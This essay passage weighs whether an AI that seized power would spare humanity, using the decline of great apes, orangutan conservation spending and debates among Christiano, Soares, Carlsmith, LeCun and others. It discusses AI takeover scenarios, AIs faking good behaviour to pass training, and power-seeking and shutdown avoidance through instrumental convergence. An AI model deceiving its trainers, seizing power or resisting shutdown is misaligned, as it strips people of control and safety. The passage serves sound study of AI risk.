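Levin's point about resistance is a good one for an AI that is still struggling for power. It is weaker once the AI has effectively all power, because it then has little to fear from angry people. Great apes have often had the middle outcome that Levin thinks unlikely, in which many die but some survive. Grauer's gorillas have declined by about 60% and western chimpanzees by about 80%, but neither is extinct. However, apes never threatened to take the land back, so people didn't have that reason to wipe them out.

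### Galaxies, peaches and apples

Suppose an AI had to give up one galaxy out of a billion to spare Earth. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that one galaxy is still a hundred billion stars. An AI that cares slightly about people may care more about what it could do with those stars.

The commenter explained this with fruit. If peaches and apples cost the same, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, unless they want variety. They don't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. A weak preference can therefore go completely unsatisfied, however rich the buyer is.

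A little algebra separates the two positions. Let *c* be the number of galaxies that sparing humans costs, *v* the value of a galaxy to the AI, and *h* the value it places on human survival. An AI that simply adds up value spares humans if:

*h* > *c* × *v*

The total number of galaxies isn't in the formula, so the size of the universe is no help. Now suppose instead that the AI sets aside a fixed share *s* of its *N* galaxies for people. It spares them if:

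*s* × *N* > *c*

Here size helps a great deal. With a billion galaxies and a cost of one, any share above a billionth is enough.

Greenblatt answered that "slight caring" meant being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, even after learning how much that billionth would buy. The commenter was instead describing a slight preference. Greenblatt conceded that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans. But people aren't like that. Even fairly strict utilitarians, who judge actions by the total good they do, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

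The commenter still thought that giving by share was a human habit, and a poor model of an AI trained by trial and error.

Between the early 2000s and the late 2010s, world output roughly doubled and spending on orangutans more than doubled, while its share of output barely changed. That is what one would expect if people set aside a share of output for orangutans. If they had treated orangutans as a purchase with a fixed price, spending should have stayed about level. This suggests that Greenblatt's kind of caring exists in humans, but it is only one case, prices rose too, and it can't establish that an AI would care in the same way.

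### Care of the wrong kind

An AI might also care about people in a way that does them no good. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives several examples. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. Or it might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms, because they outnumber all other animals.

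These are illustrations rather than forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares think that caring about people in the right way is a small target, and that developers who don't understand their own systems will probably miss it.

They also expect an AI's preferences to interfere with one another. Many people who love nature would still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. An AI that liked having humans around might similarly want to change them first. Soares made the same point to Christiano using the example of fish. For $5, Soares might give all the world's fish what they want. But if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship, he would spend it on that instead, and the fish as they are now would get nothing.

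Christiano replied that decent people don't behave like this. He said that they try something else if the creatures they want to help hate the help, and that they don't need to solve deep philosophical problems to avoid murdering somebody. Soares then raised his estimate of the chance that an AI would keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them. He thought the argument might justify a chance of at least 1 in 1,000, but hadn't settled on a figure.

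The history of apes gives each side some support. Rescuers who care about orangutans still move healthy ones out of forest where they could have stayed, and an orangutan that walks back fairly clearly preferred to stay. On the other hand, nobody has tried to breed gentler mountain gorillas, although fights between groups kill infants. People have left wild apes much as they are, even though they have bred dogs into very different animals.

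Soares would probably attribute this restraint to a lack of skill. In the 2023 post, he says people haven't replaced cows because they can't yet turn a cow's matter into anything more useful. That explanation is less convincing for gorillas, because people have known how to breed animals for thousands of years. Many conservationists want gorillas to stay wild, and would presumably still want that if gorillas were easy to alter.

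Humans, unlike orangutans, could object in words, but that helps only if the AI's kind of caring includes listening.

### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that a curious AI would keep humans because they are interesting, much as humans could wipe out chimpanzees but protect their habitat instead. But he once warned, in Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, that humans had pushed other primates into "small corners of the world" and that people might be next.

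Musk gave the fullest recent version of this argument in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI built to understand the universe would want to see what became of humanity, because people are "more interesting than rocks". He argued that killing everyone would free up enough material for only a tiny number of extra robots, all much like the ones the AI already had, and the AI would lose everything it might have learned from people.

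In a July interview, The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years. On Walter Isaacson's podcast *The Builders*, broadcast in October, he compared humans to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which people mostly watch from a distance.

The latest version comes from Elon Musk, in a *Tablet* magazine podcast released on 1 December 2026. Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* reports that he compared humanity's future to small groups of chimpanzees. Musk hoped that superintelligence would protect people, and he also gave a practical reason for keeping them. He argued that nobody has shown a digital superintelligence to be reliable, whereas humans have already proved able to survive on Earth, so they would be civilisation's safety net. He also said the chance of AI killing all or nearly all of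 humanity was not zero.

Patel raised two good objections. The first was that humans are also trying to understand the universe, but they aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people had set up protected zones for chimpanzees. That is true, but many chimpanzees live outside them, and the western subspecies' population collapsed while the zones existed. Patel's second objection was that humans may be more interesting than rocks without being the most interesting thing an AI could make from the same atoms.

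Human curiosity has both helped and harmed apes. Researchers who went to Taï to study chimpanzees kept poachers away by being there, but also passed on colds that killed some of the animals. Curiosity also led American scientists to infect captive chimpanzees with hepatitis and HIV. A curious AI would have a reason to keep some people alive, but it could still subject them to painful experiments, and it wouldn't need all eight billion of us. If Anyone Builds It adds that an AI with something like curiosity might pursue a strange version of it and keep only a modified version of humanity.

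The safety-net argument is better in one respect, because it gives even a selfish AI a use for people. But people would be useful only until the AI had proved itself reliable or built a better backup.

### What cheap care did for apes

Most great apes are declining, which is hard to explain on the hopeful view that a small amount of care would keep humans alive. In the late 2010s people spent 0.8 millionths of world output on orangutans, and orangutan numbers still fell. That share was about 800 times the billionth that Christiano thinks would save humanity.

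Human care fails orangutans partly because protecting them is expensive. Leaving all of their habitat uncleared would cost up to 0.02% of world output, which is 200,000 times a billionth. If Christiano's estimate is right, humans would be a far smaller burden on an AI than apes are on humans, so a level of care that fails apes could easily be enough for people.

However, the figure of a billionth applies only if the AI counts galaxies it won't reach for millions of years. In its first years, Earth would make up most of its resources. Someone who clears forest in Kalimantan is thinking about the next few decades of palm oil, and an impatient AI might think about Earth in much the same way.

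Poor coordination among people also explains much of the apes' decline. A single AI in control of everything wouldn't have this problem, but it might be severe among competing AIs. If their economies doubled every month, an AI that paused for a month to protect Earth would end up half the size of a rival that didn't. They would lose almost nothing if they all agreed to pause. Without an agreement, the AIs that cared least about people would grow fastest and own most of the later economy. Christiano considered this sort of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

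The ape evidence therefore somewhat supports Christiano and Greenblatt if one patient AI wins, but much less if several AIs are still fighting. No great ape species has gone extinct in modern times, even though humans could have killed them all at any point in the past 70 years, and this counts against both Yudkowsky's confidence and Levin's.

The survival of all seven species is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they have all faced the same dominant species and so are closer to one trial than to seven. Care clearly made a large difference to the mountain gorilla, but many other apes have survived because their forest was remote, swampy or too steep to farm. An AI that could build on any land would leave people far fewer places like that.

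## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Critics have disputed every part of the comparison between apes and humans. Some doubt that intelligence explains human power. Others point out that AI, unlike humans, has makers, or that people can talk to it. Great apes may also be a bad choice of animal for the comparison.

### Does intelligence give one species power over another?

Greater intelligence does not always give one species control over another. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. AI Impacts makes the same point about elephants and moths, and adds that calculators beat every human at arithmetic without having any power over people.

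A possible reply is that intelligence brings this kind of power only above some threshold. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice, but neither can build up much knowledge over many generations, so the extra intelligence helps chimpanzees get more termites without leading them to farming. Humans can build up knowledge this way, which allowed them to develop farms, cities and guns.

The threshold explains the mice but leaves the AI case uncertain, because humans are already above it and AI would be too. Nobody knows what happens when one species that accumulates knowledge meets another that does so much faster. The closest precedent is the disappearance of the Neanderthals, who also made complex tools, but that is a single case with a disputed cause.

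Carlsmith also questions whether individual intelligence is the right explanation for human dominance. A lone human with no education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, and the humans who changed the planet worked in large groups with inherited technology. But AIs could form groups and invent technology too. Human companies are limited by what people can do and, to some extent, by what they are willing to do, but a company staffed by AIs would not be. AIs also have a hardware advantage, since a computer can fill a warehouse while a brain has to fit inside a skull.

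Mike Brock, who writes a newsletter on politics, raises a different objection in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), written after he heard podcast guests compare people to animals at the mercy of a superintelligence. He objects that the gorilla gives listeners a picture of helplessness without establishing which abilities would put people in that position. By the time anyone mentions extinction, he argues, "several separate claims have been compressed into a comparative adjective": software that is better at a task is called "smarter", and smarter software is then assumed to pursue a future of its own choosing.

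Brock notes that even the definitions of intelligence differ. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, whereas Bostrom uses the word to mean roughly the ability to find effective ways to reach a goal. Neither definition implies that a system has interests of its own.

This complaint is fair to podcasts but less fair to the longer versions of the argument. Carlsmith lists the abilities that would matter: scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The AI would also have to make plans and understand how power over people would help it carry them out. Carlsmith splits the argument into six steps and gives each a probability. In 2021 he estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and a year later he raised this to more than 10%. Someone can find each step plausible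 and still think it unlikely that all six are true.

Brock also distinguishes software that selects actions leading to an outcome from a person who cares about that outcome. This distinction offers little protection, because Brock accepts that software connected to important systems can do real damage, and it can do so whether or not it feels anything.

The gorilla comparison also leaves out the possibility that people might hand over power voluntarily, which gorillas never did. But people who give an AI access to computers or money can also refuse access or attach conditions, which no gorilla could do.

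### People choose how AI is made

Carlsmith thinks a more important flaw in the comparison is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people decide what an AI learns from, which behaviour to reward and whether to release the result. In a 2024 essay, he replies to people who compare AI to aliens on their way to Earth that "we get to build the aliens in question".

However, control over training may not give control over goals. Developers choose the examples and the rewards, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers inside the AI until its behaviour scores well. Different goals can produce the same good behaviour. A new employee may work hard out of loyalty or only to get a good reference, and the manager may not find out which until the employee has a reason to behave badly.

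Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, sees no reason to expect AI to have dangerous goals. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) reports that he repeated the point in February 2026. He has no doubt that superintelligence will arrive, though he doesn't expect it to come from language models. He thinks humans want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines would want to only if people built the desire in. He has also cited orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and, in his view, have no drive to dominate.

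Orangutans are an awkward example for LeCun, because the people who cleared their forests wanted to sell palm oil, and very few wanted to dominate them. His argument makes it less likely that an AI would conquer people out of pride. But it doesn't rule out what writers on AI risk call instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals all have reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

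The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) treats this claim sceptically. It suggests that people fear a machine that wants things more than one that knows things, and raises the question of whether a machine can want anything at all. The answer matters less for the gorilla problem than it seems to, because a machine can act against someone's interests without wanting anything, as a chess program probably does when it takes an opponent's queen.

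### Could competition breed selfish AI?

LeCun's argument depends on AI staying outside evolution. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that it won't. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, some differences affect survival or reproduction, and offspring inherit those differences. AI systems differ, companies copy the successful ones and drop the rest, and new versions resemble old ones. Hendrycks concluded that competition between companies and between countries would favour deceptive, power-seeking AIs.

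In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the three conditions, but reply that dog breeding does too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from mating, so many breeds became meek and obedient. The traits that spread depend on who controls reproduction. AI is domesticated by this test, because people decide which systems to release and build on. It would go feral if it started copying itself without supervision and competing for money and computing time. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral AI could be a grave danger.

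They also doubt that market competition must make AI more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. An airline that neglects safety can go out of business. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has far more uses and its makers understand little of what happens inside it. But they point out that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. That breeding sometimes made potatoes poisonous, though.

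Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for how well they kill. Unlike a dog, an AI could also understand what it was being selected for and behave well just to pass the tests. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide selfish goals only if it already had some, so this can't explain how selection would create them. That is a good answer to Hendrycks, but the goals could come from elsewhere. For example, an AI with some other aim could seek power because power is useful for achieving it. Their paper doesn't address this possibility, known as instrumental convergence.

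Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is more dangerous because it differs from evolved species. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, compares natural selection with gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's numbers during training. Natural selection had to fit the instructions for a human being into three billion DNA letters, or about 750 megabytes. That left no room for a complete guide to when lying helps. Making people truly friendly was a simpler way to make them look like good friends.

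Gradient descent can store far more information in a model than evolution can store in a genome. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 800 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much as the human genome. An AI can therefore learn a huge number of ways to sound friendly without becoming friendly, much as a sober person can predict what a drunk person will say.

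This shows that training could produce an AI that only imitates kindness, but not that it usually will. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that gradient descent also tends towards simple solutions. A real disposition to help people might be simpler than thousands of separate rules for faking one.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the gorilla comparison may be too optimistic. Humans and gorillas are both social mammals that spend years raising each infant, which is probably one reason people feel sympathy for gorillas. An AI that lacked humans' evolved urge to dominate could also lack that evolved sympathy.

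### Talking and trading

Grace (2023) argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't talk to them, not because the gap between them is so large. This was a reply to the common argument that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants.

Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or checking foundations for rot. An ant eats about two milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million needs about two kilograms, which costs around $3. Grace guesses that the colony would accept $5 a day to clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour. Even ants with no skills could agree to leave a kitchen in return for a plate of honey in the garden.

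Humans and AI could at least discuss their conflicts, whereas humans and apes can't negotiate even when a deal would benefit both. An oil palm farmer on Borneo might gladly give an orangutan some fruit each week in exchange for it leaving the young palms alone. Neither can propose the deal, so the orangutan raids the palms and the farmer may shoot it.

But people communicate with some animals and still rarely trade with them. A dog understands that sitting earns a biscuit, but if it stars in a film, it gets the same biscuit and its owner keeps the fee. People also bred dogs to be eager to please, which costs less than paying them. Humans might do better because, unlike dogs, they can hire lawyers and compare job offers. However, slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved and still forced them to work, so a much stronger party may prefer force even when language makes trade possible.

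Human labour may also lose its value. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each concentrates on what it does relatively well. But the gain may be too small to keep the weaker party alive. Suppose a person's work is worth $5 a day to an AI, while the land and energy needed to support that person would earn the AI $20 in some other use. An AI interested only in the return would put the land and energy to that other use. Something similar happened to working horses. They could still pull ploughs, but tractors did it more cheaply, and the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about three million in 1960.

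Grace accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually. But this may come well after AI becomes powerful, and until then people might still be useful in many small ways. People could also offer not to fight or sabotage the AI, which requires no special skill. These are good reasons to expect some trade early on, but weaker reasons to expect it to last.

What the stronger party wants also matters. Grace notes that people couldn't get most of these services from ants by force. People can take an orangutan's forest by force, though, and the forest is usually what they want. Trade would protect humans who could offer an AI something that depended on their cooperation, but it would do much less for people who lived on top of something the AI wanted.

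The ability to talk can also work against the weaker side. In the same 2024 essay, Carlsmith recalls Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, until one killed him and his girlfriend in 2003. The film-maker Werner Herzog saw no understanding in the bears' faces. Carlsmith expects AIs, by contrast, to understand people extremely well, perhaps better than their friends or therapists do. Such understanding would help an AI find a fair compromise, but it would also help it talk people out of things they ought to keep, a power humans never had over gorillas.

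### Great apes compared with other animals

The argument would sound very different if it were based on another animal. All seven great ape species are threatened, as are about 60% of all primate species, according to an assessment of 504 species described in Sapiens. Mongabay's *Top 25 most threatened primates highlighted in new report urging action* (2025) puts the share at nearly two thirds. The other figures in this table come from the IUCN Red List.

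| Group | Share of species threatened |
|---|---|
| Great apes | 100% |
| Primates | About 60% |
| Amphibians | 41% |
| Mammals | 26% |
| Reptiles | 21% |
| Birds | 11% |

The fate of great apes is a very poor guide to how a species is likely to fare on a planet dominated by humans. Most mammals and birds are not threatened, even though humans could easily kill many of them.

Many species that are not threatened have still declined sharply. Price (2026), in *Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend*, reports that the vertebrate populations in one study fell by 73% on average between 1970 and 2022. This is an average across populations, so it doesn't mean that 73% of the animals disappeared. If one population falls from 50 to 5 and another from 1,000 to 900, the average decline is 50%, but only 14% of the animals are gone.

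Dogs, chickens and rats have done very well in terms of population. There are probably more than 700 million dogs, and over 25 billion chickens are alive at any time. The Red List, which doesn't cover domestic animals, classes the brown rat as Least Concern. People and their livestock make up more than 96% of all mammals by weight, according to Boudry and Friederich.

None of these animals is an appealing model for humanity. Most chickens raised for meat live only a few weeks. Cattle number over a billion, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. An AI that found people useful might likewise multiply them in a form, or under conditions, that nobody today would choose.

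Rats are unusual in that they thrive even though people try to kill them. Exterminators have cleared them from islands such as South Georgia but not from large cities. This illustrates Carlsmith's point that human control over other species has limits, although a superintelligence would probably be better than people at eradicating unwanted species.

### Why apes decline and rats don't

Breeding speed explains much of the difference. If a rat population can double every two months, it recovers from losing 90% of its members in about seven months. An ape population growing by 2% a year needs about 116 years to recover.

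Slow breeding is less dangerous for an animal that doesn't live where people want to farm or build. Whales breed slowly too, and whalers killed most of the sei whales. Nitnaware's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* reports that their number has roughly tripled since the 1970s under international protection. That is growth of about 2% a year, no faster than a healthy ape population might manage. When the hunting stopped, the whales still had their habitat, because nobody wanted the ocean for farmland. The Arabian oryx, a desert antelope that once survived only in captivity, now has more than 1,200 mature animals, and it also lives on land that is mostly useless for crops.

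Humans breed about as slowly as apes, but in their numbers, range and diet they are more like rats. That should make them far harder to wipe out by accident than orangutans. Whether humans would compete with AI for the same resources depends on what the AI needed. An AI that moved most of its industry into space might affect people about as much as people now affect sei whales. If it covered the planet with solar panels and data centres, its effect on humans would be more like people's effect on orangutans.

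Humans and apes are close kin, and people donate money to save gorillas partly because gorillas look and behave like humans. If an AI felt no such kinship with humans, the care that apes receive would be too hopeful a guide to how the AI would treat people. Nobody knows whether training on human writing would give an AI some sense of kinship.

Resemblance to humans also harms animals. Scientists experiment on monkeys because their bodies work like human ones. The long-tailed macaque, a species used in medical research, declined by at least 50% over 30 years, and the IUCN has listed it as Endangered since 2022. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has nevertheless twice declined to consider protecting it, according to Mongabay's *US declines to protect endangered monkeys used in medical research* (2026). The same agency extended protection to captive chimpanzees in 2015, after most research on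 them had become unnecessary. The macaque is less closely related to humans than the chimpanzee is, and currently more useful to them, which may explain the difference.

Using great apes as the comparison probably makes extinction look more likely than a typical species' record would. Their slow breeding and need for forest matter more to their survival than their charm does, since every great ape species is threatened despite people's affection for them. Affection seems to make more difference to how people treat individual animals, as the treatment of a sanctuary chimpanzee and a factory-farmed chicken shows.

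### Should anyone argue from animals at all?

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objects to most analogies used to argue about AI risk, including analogies to chimpanzees, aliens and octopuses. He argues that people treat these analogies as evidence when they only illustrate a claim, and that people choose whichever one suits their conclusion. One of his examples comes from AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that might tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't compare it to raising a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee analogy shows that a badly behaved AI is possible, but not that it is likely.

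Barnett expects AIs to develop within human society. They would learn from human writing and take over jobs designed for people, while companies and governments tested them at every stage. This would make them much less foreign to people than any wild animal is.

His critics reply that his picture is also a guess. Future AIs don't exist yet, so nobody can study them directly, and projecting current trends assumes that future systems will resemble today's in the ways that matter. Someone who uses an analogy at least makes the comparison explicit, so others can challenge it.

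Barnett is right that no fact about gorillas can establish the probability of an AI takeover. The fate of apes can still disprove some general claims, such as that a powerful species harms a weaker one only out of hatred. It also suggests ways AI might harm or protect people, and researchers can check each one against what is known about AI.

The table shows how closely the main processes that affect apes could apply to humans. The ratings are judgements about a world in which AI has already gained power over humans. "Close" means that a process could affect people in much the same way, "partial" means that something important is different, and "none" means that the process depends on something AI would lack.

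| What happens to apes | Counterpart for humans | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People clear their forest for farms and mines | Close | AI could want the land, water and energy that people live on |
| Roads and settlers do damage far beyond the site | Close | Heat and pollution from AI's industry could reach everyone |
| Farmers kill them for raiding crops | Close | People who sabotaged AI's machines would give it a similar motive |
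| Hunters kill them for meat | None | AI doesn't eat |
| Traffickers sell their infants | None | AI has no obvious use for human children as pets |
| Small yearly losses slowly empty a forest | Partial | Humans breed slowly too, but there are billions of them and they would notice |
| They catch human colds | None | AI carries no viruses that infect people, though it could make one as a weapon |
| Well-meaning people harm them by mistake | Partial | AI could misjudge what people need, but people could tell it |
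| They survive on land nobody wants | Partial | People can live almost anywhere, but can't do without a livable climate |
| They lose skills that they learn from each other | Partial | People might stop practising what AI does better, but they can keep written records |
| Guards and vets protect them | Partial | AI could do this far better, but it would need a reason to |
| Protection fails because many owners decide separately | Partial | Competing AIs could have this problem, but a single AI in control would not |
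| Rescuers move them for their own good | Close | AI could overrule people because it thought it knew better |
| Zoos confine them and control their breeding | Partial | AI could do the same, but people would understand what it was doing and might resist |
| Scientists experiment on them | Partial | A curious AI might do so, but it could also learn from volunteers |
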